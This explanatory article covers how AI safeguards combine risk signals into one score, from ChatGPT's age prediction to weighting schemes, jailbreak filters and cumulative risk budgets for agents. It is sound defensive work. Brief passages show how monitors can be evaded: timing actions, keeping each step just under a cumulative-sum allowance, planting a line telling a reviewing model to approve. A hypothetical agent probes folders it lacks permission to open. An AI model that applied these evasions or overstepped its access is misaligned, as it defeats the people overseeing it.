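# Combining several risk signals into one score for decisions about AI systems

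## What a composite risk score is and what goes into it

A composite risk score is one number that a system computes from several measurements and uses to choose a response. Lenders use such scores to decide on loans, and hospitals use them to rank patients. In AI, a safeguard makes the decision just before a chatbot answers a request or an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by sending email or editing files) carries out an action. The safeguard must allow the request or action, restrict it, block it or send it to a person. The measurements behind the score are called risk signals, and they bear on whether a request, an account or an action is harmful. A single signal is rarely enough to decide, and people who build safeguards disagree about how to combine several, or whether to combine them at all.

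### Age prediction in ChatGPT

In January 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four inputs: how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user stated. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. Although being under 18 is not itself a harm, the estimate works as a risk score because it determines which protections apply. An account estimated to belong to someone under 18 is meant to get less graphic violence, no sexual or violent role play, and fewer depictions of self-harm. Since August, OpenAI has also automatically placed such accounts in the teen version of ChatGPT, which *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes.

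The estimate can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later. An adult misclassified as a teenager can appeal by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI then stops predicting the age of that account's user. When the estimate is uncertain or information is missing, OpenAI applies the teen protections.

The three documents disclose a fair amount about the inputs and the appeal, but almost nothing about accuracy. None gives the weight of any signal, the cut-off or an error rate, and the help page says only that "Age prediction is not perfect."

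In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* repeats that figure alongside an estimate of 100 million users under 18 a week. OpenAI replied, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, that the algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. Multiplying the two figures gives 12 million teenagers, but this probably overstates the number without protections, because teenagers who give their real age at sign-up get them whatever the model predicts. The 12% also leaves out how often the system classifies adults as minors. This matters because a model that put every account in teen mode would never miss a minor but would misclassify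 every adult. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* recounts complaints from adults who were put in teen mode, but these complaints don't show how often it happens.

An outside test followed in October, reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US research and advocacy group Common Sense Media. Testers opened accounts with an adult age and then behaved like teenagers. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports that they sent 982 prompts over a week, with mentions of middle school, puberty, homework and parents who had to drive them places. No account switched to teen mode, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

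The test cannot yield an error rate. The model classifies accounts, so the number of trials is the number of accounts, which is presumably far smaller than the 982 prompts. If the accounts were new, the model also had little history to work with. According to Daily Sabah's *ChatGPT for Teens deemed ‘unacceptable risk’ to children*, OpenAI disputed the assessment, saying that much of the testing may have come before parental controls were fully active. That objection concerns alerts to parents and does not obviously affect the age test. The test does show that plainly stating an age in the chat is not enough to move an account, though a parent might well assume it is.

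### Four kinds of signal

The inputs to ChatGPT's age model are typical of composite risk scores. They are easier to tell apart in a workplace example, such as an agent that works in a company's finance department and is about to email a spreadsheet to an address outside the company.

Metadata are facts about a request or action other than its content. Here, the tool is email, the company has never written to the recipient's domain, and the time is 02:40. For ChatGPT, metadata also include account age and stated age. Metadata are very easy to collect, and rewording a request does not change them, but an attacker who knows that the time affects the score can wait until morning.

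Behavioural history is what the same account, session or agent has done before. Suppose this agent tried earlier in the session to open two folders it didn't have permission to access. Those attempts are unrelated to the email, but most people would want to know about them before the spreadsheet is sent.

A safeguard that relies on an account's history can miss the first serious event on an account with no earlier signs of risk. The Youth AI Safety Institute suspects that ChatGPT's alerts to parents have this problem. Its testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parents' accounts, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert. The four alerts they received came from accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI told the institute that alerts do not work until two accounts have been linked for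 about three hours. Some of the test accounts had been linked that long and others had not, but the institute does not say how many, so both explanations remain possible.

The next kind of signal is the comparison with a baseline, meaning statistics of normal activity. A raw count means little without one. Say the account behind our agent reads 4 files in an average session, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2. In this session it has read 12. The usual way to express the gap is a z-score, which counts standard deviations:

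z = (observed − mean) / standard deviation = (12 − 4) / 2 = 4

For a colleague's account with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the same 12 reads would give z = 0.4, which is unremarkable. The conversion puts file reads, login hours and megabytes sent on one scale, adjusted to each account.

A session with z = 4 could be extremely rare or could happen every month, depending on how the counts are distributed. If they followed a bell curve, a session this far above the mean would turn up about once in 32,000. File reads do not follow a bell curve, because most sessions are small and a few are very large. With no assumption about the shape of the distribution, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most 1/(1 + z²) of sessions, or 1 in 17, lie this far above the mean. It is safer to check where 12 ranks among the account's past sessions, but this requires a long record, which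 a new account does not have. An unusual session may also be harmless, for example if the finance department is closing its books at the end of a quarter.

The last kind of signal is model judgement, a risk rating from a trained classifier or a language model that reads the content. In the example, a language model receives the user's original instruction, the email and the spreadsheet, and returns 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 because nobody asked for the file to go to this address. An activation probe is a similar tool that uses less compute. It is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes on the way to its output. Model judgement is the only signal here that uses both the spreadsheet's contents and what the user wanted, but it is also the one that text can mislead. For example, a line in the spreadsheet could tell any reviewing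 model to approve it.

### From signals to a response

To turn four readings into one decision, a system has to put them on a common scale, combine them, and compare the result with one or more thresholds, the scores at which the response changes. The table shows these steps for the spreadsheet, using a weighted sum and illustrative numbers. The z-score is capped at 5, then divided by 5.

| Signal | Reading | On a 0–1 scale | Weight | Contribution |
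|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | new outside domain, 02:40 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Behavioural history | two refused folder requests | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Comparison with baseline | z = 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Model judgement | rating of 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Composite risk score | | | | 0.62 |

Suppose the company allows actions that score below 0.3, restricts those from 0.3 to 0.6, sends those from 0.6 to 0.85 to a person for review, and blocks anything higher. Restricting this email would mean sending it without the attachment. Its score is 0.62, so it waits for a person to review it.

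The total barely reaches the threshold for human review. If the language model had returned 0.6, the total would have been 0.58, and the email would have been sent without its attachment and without human review. Missing data can change the total even more. If the account is new and has no baseline, the total is 0.46 when the system counts the missing signal as zero and 0.66 when it assumes the worst case. OpenAI takes a similarly cautious approach by applying teen protections when information is incomplete, which can restrict adults who have little account history.

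The weighted sum ranks actions by risk, so a higher score should mean a riskier action. Nothing in the calculation makes a score of 0.62 equal to a 62% chance of harm. For that, the scores would have to be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies and about 62% of all actions scoring 0.62 turn out to be harmful. Ranking and calibration are independent properties. Squaring every score keeps the actions in the same order but destroys the calibration. A system that gives every action the average rate of harm is perfectly calibrated but can't tell riskier actions from safer ones.

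If the score is a calibrated probability p, a company can calculate its review threshold from costs. Let L be the loss from a leak and R the cost of a needless review. A review is worthwhile when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × R, that is, when p is above R / (L + R). If a leak is 50 times as costly as a needless review, a person should review everything above 1/51, or about 2%. If the score only ranks cases, the company has to find its threshold by trying different values on past cases with known outcomes instead.

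### Measuring the errors

Once a detector has a threshold, several rates describe its performance. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If the Journal's figure is right, ChatGPT's age model at one point had a true positive rate of 88% for minors, and its false positive rate for adults is unknown. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, which matters to a reviewer with a queue of alerts.

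Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases that are harmful. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Precision is 90 / 1,089, or about 8%. Eleven out of twelve alerts are false, even though most people would call the detector good if they heard its two rates. At five minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about 91 hours to clear the queue.

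Raising the true positive rate to 100% would only raise precision to 9%. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, but the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09% for half the alarms to be genuine. This is a large part of why combining signals is appealing, since a second signal that does not flag most of those 999 harmless actions would help more than a more accurate version of the first.

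Even 8% is about 80 times the base rate of 0.1%. Blocking every flagged action on that evidence would be hard to defend, but reviewing each one is reasonable, which is one reason milder responses exist.

Many papers summarise a detector with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so it is unaffected by calibration or the base rate. The detector in the table, treated as a yes-or-no output, has an AUROC of 0.945, but eleven in twelve of its alarms are false, which a reader could not tell from the AUROC alone.

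Age prediction is an easier case in this respect, because minors on ChatGPT are not rare. The press reports give a figure of 100 million minors a week, and OpenAI claims more than one billion weekly users, so the base rate is very roughly one in ten (lower among accounts with a stated adult age, which are the ones that matter). If the false positive rate is 5%, which is a guess, the model would flag 88 minors and 45 adults in every 1,000 accounts, and about two in three flags would be correct. Across a billion users, the same rate would put about 45 million adults in teen mode. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easy it is to appeal with a selfie, which AUROC does not measure.

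### Four views on what to do with the signals

The weights in the spreadsheet example came from nowhere, and there are four broad positions on what should take their place.

- Fixed weights: choose a few sensible signals, give them simple weights in advance and leave them alone, because known cases of harm are too few to support anything finer.
- Learned weights: fit the weights to cases with known outcomes, often with a meta-classifier (a model whose inputs are the outputs of other detectors), because people guess badly at how much each signal adds to the rest.
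- One model that weighs everything: hand all the evidence to a capable language model and let it judge, because twelve file reads mean one thing at the end of a quarter and another at 02:40 on a holiday.
- Separate signals: compute no single score and let each signal trigger its own response, or arrange the detectors in a cascade where a cheap one passes suspicious cases to a costlier one, because a sum can bury one loud alarm under several quiet readings.

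Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether the signals fail on different cases, because if two detectors miss the same harmful actions, no weighting of them will catch those actions. Another is how much a combination improves on the best single signal when researchers measure the gain properly, since comparing it with a weak signal can make it look better than it is. A third is whether the score stays accurate, since one that did well on last year's cases may do worse once the agents, users and attackers have changed.

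## The case for fixed, simple weights

The spreadsheet example used weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. With 0.25 on every signal, the score would have been 0.60 instead of 0.62, and the email would still have gone to a person, but only just. Supporters of fixed weights think this is typical, and that the choice of signals matters far more than the exact weights. Most of the evidence comes from psychology and economics, where researchers have compared simple weights with fitted ones for more than fifty years.

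### Building the score by hand

The builder first adjusts the signals so that a higher value always means more risk. Account age has to be flipped, because older accounts are usually safer. The builder then puts the signals on a common scale, because signals with a wider range would otherwise count for more. If the metadata reading only moves between 0.5 and 0.6 while the model judgement moves between 0 and 1, metadata will have almost no effect on the ranking, even with equal weights. The rest of the calculation works as in the spreadsheet example.

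With fixed weights, only setting the threshold requires cases with known outcomes. A company that has just deployed its first agent and has no incidents on record can still compute a score.

### Dawes's comparisons

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes distinguished two kinds of weighted sum. A proper linear model has weights chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, usually by regression. An improper one has weights from some other source, such as intuition, equal weighting, or chance. Dawes drew on five comparisons that he and Corrigan had published in 1974.

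In one task, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality test to judge which of 861 psychiatric patients were neurotic and which psychotic. Two more tasks were to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois from 10 measures, including aptitude tests, college grades and peer ratings. The judges were 80 students at Illinois in one and 41 at Oregon in the other. The next task was to predict how Oregon's faculty would later rate 111 graduate students, given a test score, college grades and the selectivity of each student's college. In the last, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, eccentricity and greyness.

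The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation). "Regression" means weights fitted on one group of cases and tested on another. "Best in hindsight" means the weights that fit the whole sample best, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Task | Human judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression | Best in hindsight |
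|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time. The two rows on grades use the same 90 students, so they count as one comparison with regression. On that count, equal weights beat regression twice and clearly lost once, on the psychiatric patients, where regression explained 21% of the variance and equal weights explained 12%.

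Sample size probably explains much of this. The psychiatric data had 78 patients per signal, and the grades data had only 9 students. Dawes reports that regression needs about 15 to 20 cases per signal before it does better than equal weights on new cases. That is only 60 to 80 cases for four signals, but where harm is rare, the number of harmful cases matters most, because another thousand harmless actions add little information about what harm looks like. The earlier *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) recommended regression whenever a reasonable sample of outcomes exists.

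The "model of the judges" is a weighted sum fitted to an expert's own ratings, and researchers had found that it predicted outcomes better than the expert did. Dawes at first thought this was because the sum captured the expert's principles and left out the fatigue, headaches and boredom. Then he had an assistant generate 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, fixing only whether each weight was positive or negative, and on average these did about as well as the models of the judges. Equal weights did better than both. This evidence therefore supports equal weights more than weights an expert chooses by feel. Arguing over whether metadata deserves a weight of 0.2 or 0.3 is probably a poor use of a security team's time.

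The expert still has to choose and measure the signals. Dawes cites a study in which doctors rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the doctors' ratings of the features did.

A result in the 1979 paper should make safeguard builders more careful. Loan officers who had to pick which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt were right 74% of the time. Regression models were right about 78% of the time, and a single ratio, assets to liabilities, was right 80% of the time. The ratio beat the models by only about one firm, but in this case combining signals did not improve on the best single signal.

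Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that a correlation doesn't reflect how serious different errors are. Dawes replied that a graduate school only has to rank its applicants and take the best ones. That is a fair answer for admissions, but a safeguard has to decide on each action as it arrives, and its decisions depend on a small number of very high scores. A composite can correlate well with harm overall and still perform badly among those high scores.

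### Why the weights matter so little

Simple weights work mainly because changing the weights near their best values barely changes the result. Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" for this. Suppose two uncorrelated signals are on the same scale, and the ideal score gives the first twice the weight of the second. A score with equal weights correlates 0.95 with the ideal one, so it loses only 5% of the ideal score's correlation with the outcome. Even a score that reverses the ideal weights correlates 0.80 with the ideal one.

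If the two signals correlate with each other at 0.5, those figures rise to 0.98 and 0.93. When signals overlap, shifting weight from one to the other changes less. Unfortunately overlap also reduces what there is to gain from combining them, as a formula that Dawes derives in a footnote makes clear. For M signals on a common scale,

correlation of the equal-weighted score with harm = M × v / √(M + M(M − 1) × r)

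where v is the signals' average correlation with harm and r is their average correlation with each other. Four signals with v = 0.3 give 0.60 together if they are uncorrelated, but only 0.33 if r = 0.8. In the second case the builder can stop worrying about the weights, and could probably drop three of the signals too.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have the same problem when they combine several models' forecasts of, say, next year's inflation. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Stock and Watson compared many weighting schemes in 2004 and found that the best often adapted little or not at all to past data. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle because, in theory, the best combination gives more weight to the more accurate models. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over fifty years of research, reports that a simple average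 often beats more complicated schemes.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the result to error in estimating the weights from limited data. Suppose, for example, that two forecasts have uncorrelated errors, with variances (average squared errors) of 1 and 1.5. The ideal weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so knowing the ideal weights exactly would reduce the error variance by only 4%. Someone who estimates the first weight from past data as 0.75 gets an error variance of 0.656, which is worse than with equal weights.

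With ordinary regression and well-behaved errors, estimated weights start to outperform equal weights on average after roughly 24 past cases in this example. If the variances are 1 and 1.1, the ideal weights are much closer to equal, and it takes about 440 cases. If the variances are 1 and 4, a few cases are enough. The advice to keep weights equal therefore depends heavily on how similar the signals are in quality.

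*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that an estimated weight can be further from the optimum than an equal weight, and that changes in the underlying process make estimated weights even less stable. *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016) shows that estimating the weights can bias a combination even when every forecast in it is unbiased. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives less support to simple averages. It argues that random variation in the underlying forecasts can obscure even large differences due to the weights, so some studies that found no benefit from better weights may have been unable to detect one.

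Inflation models tend to predict the same thing from similar data, with similar accuracy. Account age and a language model's assessment of an email are much less alike, so the puzzle is weaker evidence for using simple weights in a safeguard that combines them. It applies more directly to a panel of similar detectors. Anthropic, for example, found equal weights close to optimal when it combined detectors in its jailbreak defence Constitutional Classifiers++.

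### Fixed formulas in current safeguards

Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025), in *Sentra-Guard*, describe a filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules. It translates each prompt into English and computes three scores:

- the confidence of a classifier trained on harmful and harmless prompts
- the prompt's similarity to stored examples of both kinds
- the judgement of a general language model that had no training on jailbreaks ("zero-shot")

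The final score is S = w₁ × classifier + w₂ × similarity + w₃ × zero-shot. If S reaches the threshold, the filter blocks the prompt. If S is close to the threshold or the three scores disagree, a person decides. In the published algorithm, the check for blocking comes first, so the reviewer would only see prompts that score below the threshold. Prompts that the reviewer confirms are harmful join the stored examples, so the similarity score can pick up new attacks without changing the weights. Hasan and colleagues report that adding 500 such prompts raised recall by 4.2% and cut false positives by 11%.

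They do not give the weights or explain how they chose them. They tuned the threshold on HarmBench-28K, which they also used for their main test. On that test, the filter was 99.98% accurate. It missed one harmful prompt out of 24,145 and wrongly flagged seven harmless ones, including some with technical terms such as "bomb calorimeter".

These results are hard to accept as they stand. The test was supposed to use 15% of the dataset, which would be about 4,200 prompts if the dataset's name reflects its size. The paper describes a second dataset both as training material and as held back for testing. The reported speeds are also odd, because the zero-shot model takes 385 milliseconds alone, but the whole filter, which waits for that model, averages 47 milliseconds. The paper claims that no single component matches the combination, but it gives a separate result for only one of the three, the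 zero-shot model, at 88.76%. Without results for the classifier alone or for equal weights, readers can't tell whether the weighted sum helps.

*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) gives its whole formula. The system rewrites each prompt five times to strip away role play and other disguises, and four language models rate the original and every rewrite from 0 to 10. Each version's score is the plain average of its four ratings. The system blocks the prompt if any version scores 6 or more and passes it unchanged if all score below 3. Otherwise, it adds a warning, and if the rewrites score higher on average than the original, it sends the riskiest rewrite to the model instead.

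Averaging suits the four ratings because they all apply to the same text and use the same scale. Across the rewrites, the system takes the maximum, because one rewrite that exposes a harmful request is enough reason to block it. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the defence stopped all the tested attacks but refused 12% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 10% without the defence. On a version of Llama 3 without safety training, it stopped 91% of the attacks and refused 8% of the harmless requests. These results are for the complete system, and the rewriting may have contributed more to them than the averaging.

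### Adding up risk over several steps

Fixed rules can combine scores over time as well as across signals, which matters because an agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look only slightly suspicious. The simplest rule is to keep the highest score so far. This preserves any serious alarm, but a longer session is also more likely to include a false one. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 63% of harmless 100-step sessions will have at least one.

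A decayed running average gives recent steps more weight:

A(t) = d × A(t−1) + (1 − d) × x(t)

Here x(t) is the score of step t, and d, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old scores fade. A third rule, the cumulative sum, comes from industrial quality control:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

At each step, the rule subtracts the allowance k from the risk score and adds the result to the sum, which never drops below zero. Scores above k raise the sum and scores below k lower it. Without k, any session would trigger an alarm if it ran long enough.

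Say a company reviews any action that scores 0.6 or more, and uses the same threshold for each running total. With d = 0.7, k = 0.3 and both totals starting at zero, a six-step session might look like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the step | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Highest so far | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decayed average | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
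| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

No single step's score reaches 0.6, but the cumulative sum passes it at step 5. The decayed average cannot reach 0.6 here, because an average never exceeds the largest score in it. It would need a lower threshold, such as 0.35.

The value of k is hard to choose well. If k is 0.3 but normal steps average 0.35, the sum drifts up by 0.05 a step and a typical harmless session triggers an alarm after 12 steps. An attacker who knows k can keep every step at 0.29 and never trigger an alarm.

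*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each task a risk budget. Each step gets a risk score, based partly on rules about the tool and its arguments and partly on a language model's rating. The scores add up over the task, so a risky early step leaves less of the budget for later ones. Before an action, the system samples several possible outputs, estimates their risk scores, and checks whether a weighted average of the worst scores fits within the remaining budget.

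The risk budget is based on the worst outcomes because an ordinary average can hide them. If an action has a 1% chance of causing 50 units of harm and otherwise causes none, its average harm is 0.5, but the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is 10. With 5 units left in the budget, the action would be allowed under the first measure and blocked under the second. In tests with Llama 3 70B, Pan and colleagues cut the success rate of direct prompt injection (malicious instructions placed in the user's request) from 88% to 44%, while the best of the other defences tested cut it to 71%. Unlike the cumulative sum, this budget makes no allowance for small risks, so a long task made up of mildly risky but legitimate steps can use it up.

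### Where a fixed sum goes wrong

Dawes's random weights worked because someone had already chosen whether each signal should raise or lower the score. If two signals are uncorrelated and on the same scale, and the ideal score is the first minus the second, then adding them instead gives a result that has no correlation with the ideal. The right direction for a signal can also change. For example, a new account stops being a warning sign once attackers start buying old ones.

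Signals also need to be of roughly similar quality. By the formula above, adding a second, uncorrelated signal at equal weight helps only if its correlation with harm is at least 41% of the first one's. If the two signals correlate with each other at 0.5, the figure is 73%. Dawes planned to study next how weak or redundant a signal can be before giving it equal weight does damage. A builder who knows that one signal is much better can reasonably double its weight by hand, as was done for model judgement in the spreadsheet example. Knowing this takes some evidence about signal quality, which a new system may not have.

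A weighted sum also treats each signal's contribution as the same whatever the others show. Often this does little harm. The formula for the ellipses in Dawes's last task consisted entirely of products of their features, and equal weights still reached 0.97, because a higher value on any feature always meant a higher total. The trouble starts when one signal reverses the meaning of another. Suppose a company has office accounts, which people use during the day, and backup agents, which run at night:

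| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Office account | normal | suspicious |
| Backup agent | suspicious | normal |

Suppose the score adds a if an event happens at night and b if it involves a backup agent, and the alarm goes off when the score reaches a positive threshold T. The alarm must go off for an office account at night, so a must be at least T, and for a backup agent by day, so b must also be at least T. A backup agent at night then scores a + b, which is at least 2T, so the most ordinary event in the table gets the highest score. No choice of weights avoids this, and regression on the same two signals would fail in the same way.

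The builder can fix it by replacing both signals with a single signal for whether the activity falls outside the account's usual hours. This keeps the formula simple, and Dawes thought experts were good at this kind of work. But someone has to notice the interaction first, and an agent with access to dozens of tools has many pairs of signals to check.

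## The case for learning the weights from outcomes

Choosing weights by hand means guessing how much the signals overlap and spotting every case where one reverses the meaning of another. Supporters of learned weights would rather estimate both from past cases. Given enough sessions with known outcomes, a meta-classifier can learn what each signal adds to the others. A short calculation shows how much this can matter.

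### Multiplying the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a reading points to harm. It is the chance of that reading in a harmful case divided by the chance of it in a harmless one. If half of harmful sessions include a refused folder request but only a tenth of harmless sessions do, a refused request has a ratio of 5.

Bayes' rule combines such ratios with the base rate, written as odds. If the signals are independent of each other among harmful cases and also among harmless ones, the ratios simply multiply:

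posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ × LR₄

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, so the prior odds are 1:999. For the email with the spreadsheet, suppose the likelihood ratios are 3 for metadata, 5 for behavioural history, 4 for the comparison with the baseline and 20 for model judgement. Their product is 1,200, so the posterior odds are 1,200:999 and the probability of harm is about 55%. With model judgement alone, it would be about 2%.

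Suppose the language model read the session's history before it rated the email. It would have rated some harmless sessions highly just because of the refused requests. Among highly rated sessions, refused requests might then appear in 60% of the harmful ones and 40% of the harmless ones, so the history contributes a ratio of only 1.5 once the rating is included. The product drops to 360 and the probability to about 26%. Using the full 5 would count the same refusals twice, and a company that blocks anything above 50% would block this email by mistake.

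Few people could guess that 1.5, but a regression on past cases can estimate it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so under independence Bayes' rule is itself a weighted sum, in which every signal enters as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio with a weight of 1. Logistic regression keeps the sum and fits the weights:

log odds of harm = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

The regression picks the values of b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If the x's are log-likelihood ratios and the signals are independent, the weights will be near 1. In the example, reducing the ratio for history from 5 to 1.5 is equivalent to giving history a weight of 0.25, although a regression might apply some of that discount to model judgement instead.

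If a company accidentally enters the same detector into the score twice, with a ratio of 20 each time, multiplying the ratios gives 400. Logistic regression discounts the duplicate by giving the two copies weights that add up to 1, so together they count for 20, as they should. However, the data don't determine how to divide the weight between the copies, because weights of 1 and 0 fit exactly as well as 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2.

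### Stacking

Many of the signals in a safeguard come from trained models, and the meta-classifier must not learn from scores that those models gave to their own training cases. *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) describes the usual way to avoid this. Suppose a company has 12,000 past sessions with known outcomes and wants to combine two detectors, one that reads text and one that reads account history.

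1. Set aside 2,000 sessions for a final test, and split the other 10,000 into five parts, or folds, of 2,000.
2. Train both detectors on four folds and have them score the fifth. Repeat this until each fold has been the one left out. Every session now has two out-of-fold predictions, from detectors that never trained on it.
3. Fit the meta-classifier on 10,000 rows, each with the two scores and the real outcome.
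4. Retrain both detectors on all 10,000 sessions, so that the versions in use have learned from every case.
5. Run the complete system on the 2,000 sessions from step 1.

Wolpert left out one case at a time, which here would mean training each detector 10,000 times. Folds require far fewer training runs. All sessions from one account should go in the same fold, because a detector could otherwise do well just by recognising the account. Signals that weren't trained on the company's cases, such as account age or the rating of an off-the-shelf language model, don't need folds.

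Suppose we skip step 2 and the history detector has memorised its training sessions. It flags all the harmful sessions and none of the harmless ones in that set, but only 40% of the harmful and 5% of the harmless sessions in new data. The text detector flags 80% and 2%, on old and new sessions alike. A meta-classifier fitted on in-sample scores will rely entirely on the history detector, because its scores match every recorded outcome. In use, the system will catch half as much harm as the text detector alone and raise two and a half times as many false alarms. Real detectors rarely memorise everything, but whichever one overfits most will get too much weight.

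Wolpert also pointed out that older ways of combining models, such as picking the one with the best cross-validation score or taking a plain average, are special cases of stacking. He called both "extraordinarily dumb" and expected a cleverer combining model to improve on them, perhaps by a lot. This is in tension with Dawes's results, where equal weights often beat regression. The difference may be partly because Wolpert mostly assumed data without noise, while Dawes's tasks had noisy outcomes and sometimes very few cases. Wolpert conceded that a single model will sometimes beat the stack, and that choosing the combining model was still a "black art".

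*Issues in Stacked Generalization* found that stacking works best when the combining model receives the detectors' confidence as well as their predictions. In a safeguard, this means passing on the language model's score of 0.7 and not just the label "suspicious", which would be the same for 0.51 and 0.99.

### A worked case

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, used stacking to find hallucinations (fluent text with no basis in the audio) in the output of the speech-recognition model Whisper. Their first detector used features of the text, several of which compare the transcript with a correct one. The second detector used Whisper's activations, much as an activation probe does. They gave a logistic meta-classifier the two detectors' out-of-fold probabilities and the length of the recording, using five folds and keeping each speaker's recordings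 in the same fold. The table includes F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| | Text detector | Internal-state detector | Meta-classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.1% | 66.7% | 65.7% |
| Precision | 54.4% | 58.1% | 71.0% |
| F1 | 62.8% | 62.1% | 68.3% |
| AUROC | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.900 |

The combination has the best F1 and AUROC but the lowest recall. For every 100 hallucinations, it catches 66 and raises about 27 false alarms, while the text detector catches 74 and raises about 62. Someone who has to check every alarm would probably prefer the combination, but someone for whom any miss is unacceptable would want to lower its threshold before using it.

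The text detector needs a correct transcript, which nobody has when Whisper is transcribing live speech, so this exact combination is only useful for evaluation. The comparison also leaves out a plain average of the two detectors, so it's unclear how much fitting the weights helped.

### Logistic regression or trees

The main alternative to a logistic meta-classifier is gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions with a score at the end of each path. Gradient boosting adds up the scores of many small trees, fitting each new tree to the errors the previous ones left.

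Trees can handle the office accounts and backup agents, which the weighted sum could not. One question about the time and one about the type of account separate all four combinations. Logistic regression can also do this if the builder adds a third input that equals 1 only for a backup agent at night. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, the two normal cases score 0 and the two suspicious ones score 1. But one detector for AI agents has 42 inputs, so its builder would have to check 861 pairs to find which ones need an added input.

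Trees also handle missing signals better. A new account has no baseline, but logistic regression needs a number for it. The usual fix is to fill in the average and add a yes-or-no input for "baseline missing". Common tree software instead learns which path suits cases with no value at each question. Both approaches learn what a missing value meant in the training data, so they will give the wrong score if it meant a new account then but now means that someone has deleted the logs.

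Because trees are flexible, they can also learn patterns that make no sense. With few harmful cases, a tree may learn that 14 file reads are safer than 12 because of two or three odd sessions. A monotonic constraint prevents this by forbidding the score to fall when a particular signal rises. It also stops an attacker from lowering the score by behaving more suspiciously on that signal. In logistic regression, requiring the signal's weight to be zero or more gives the same protection. The constraint only suits signals with a fixed direction, such as model judgement. It would not suit "night", because the score for backup agents should fall at night.

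Trees also need more data than logistic regression, which has five numbers to estimate for four signals. A hundred trees with four end points each have 400 scores and 300 cut-offs, and 100 harmful cases provide little data for estimating that many, even though the software keeps each tree's contribution small.

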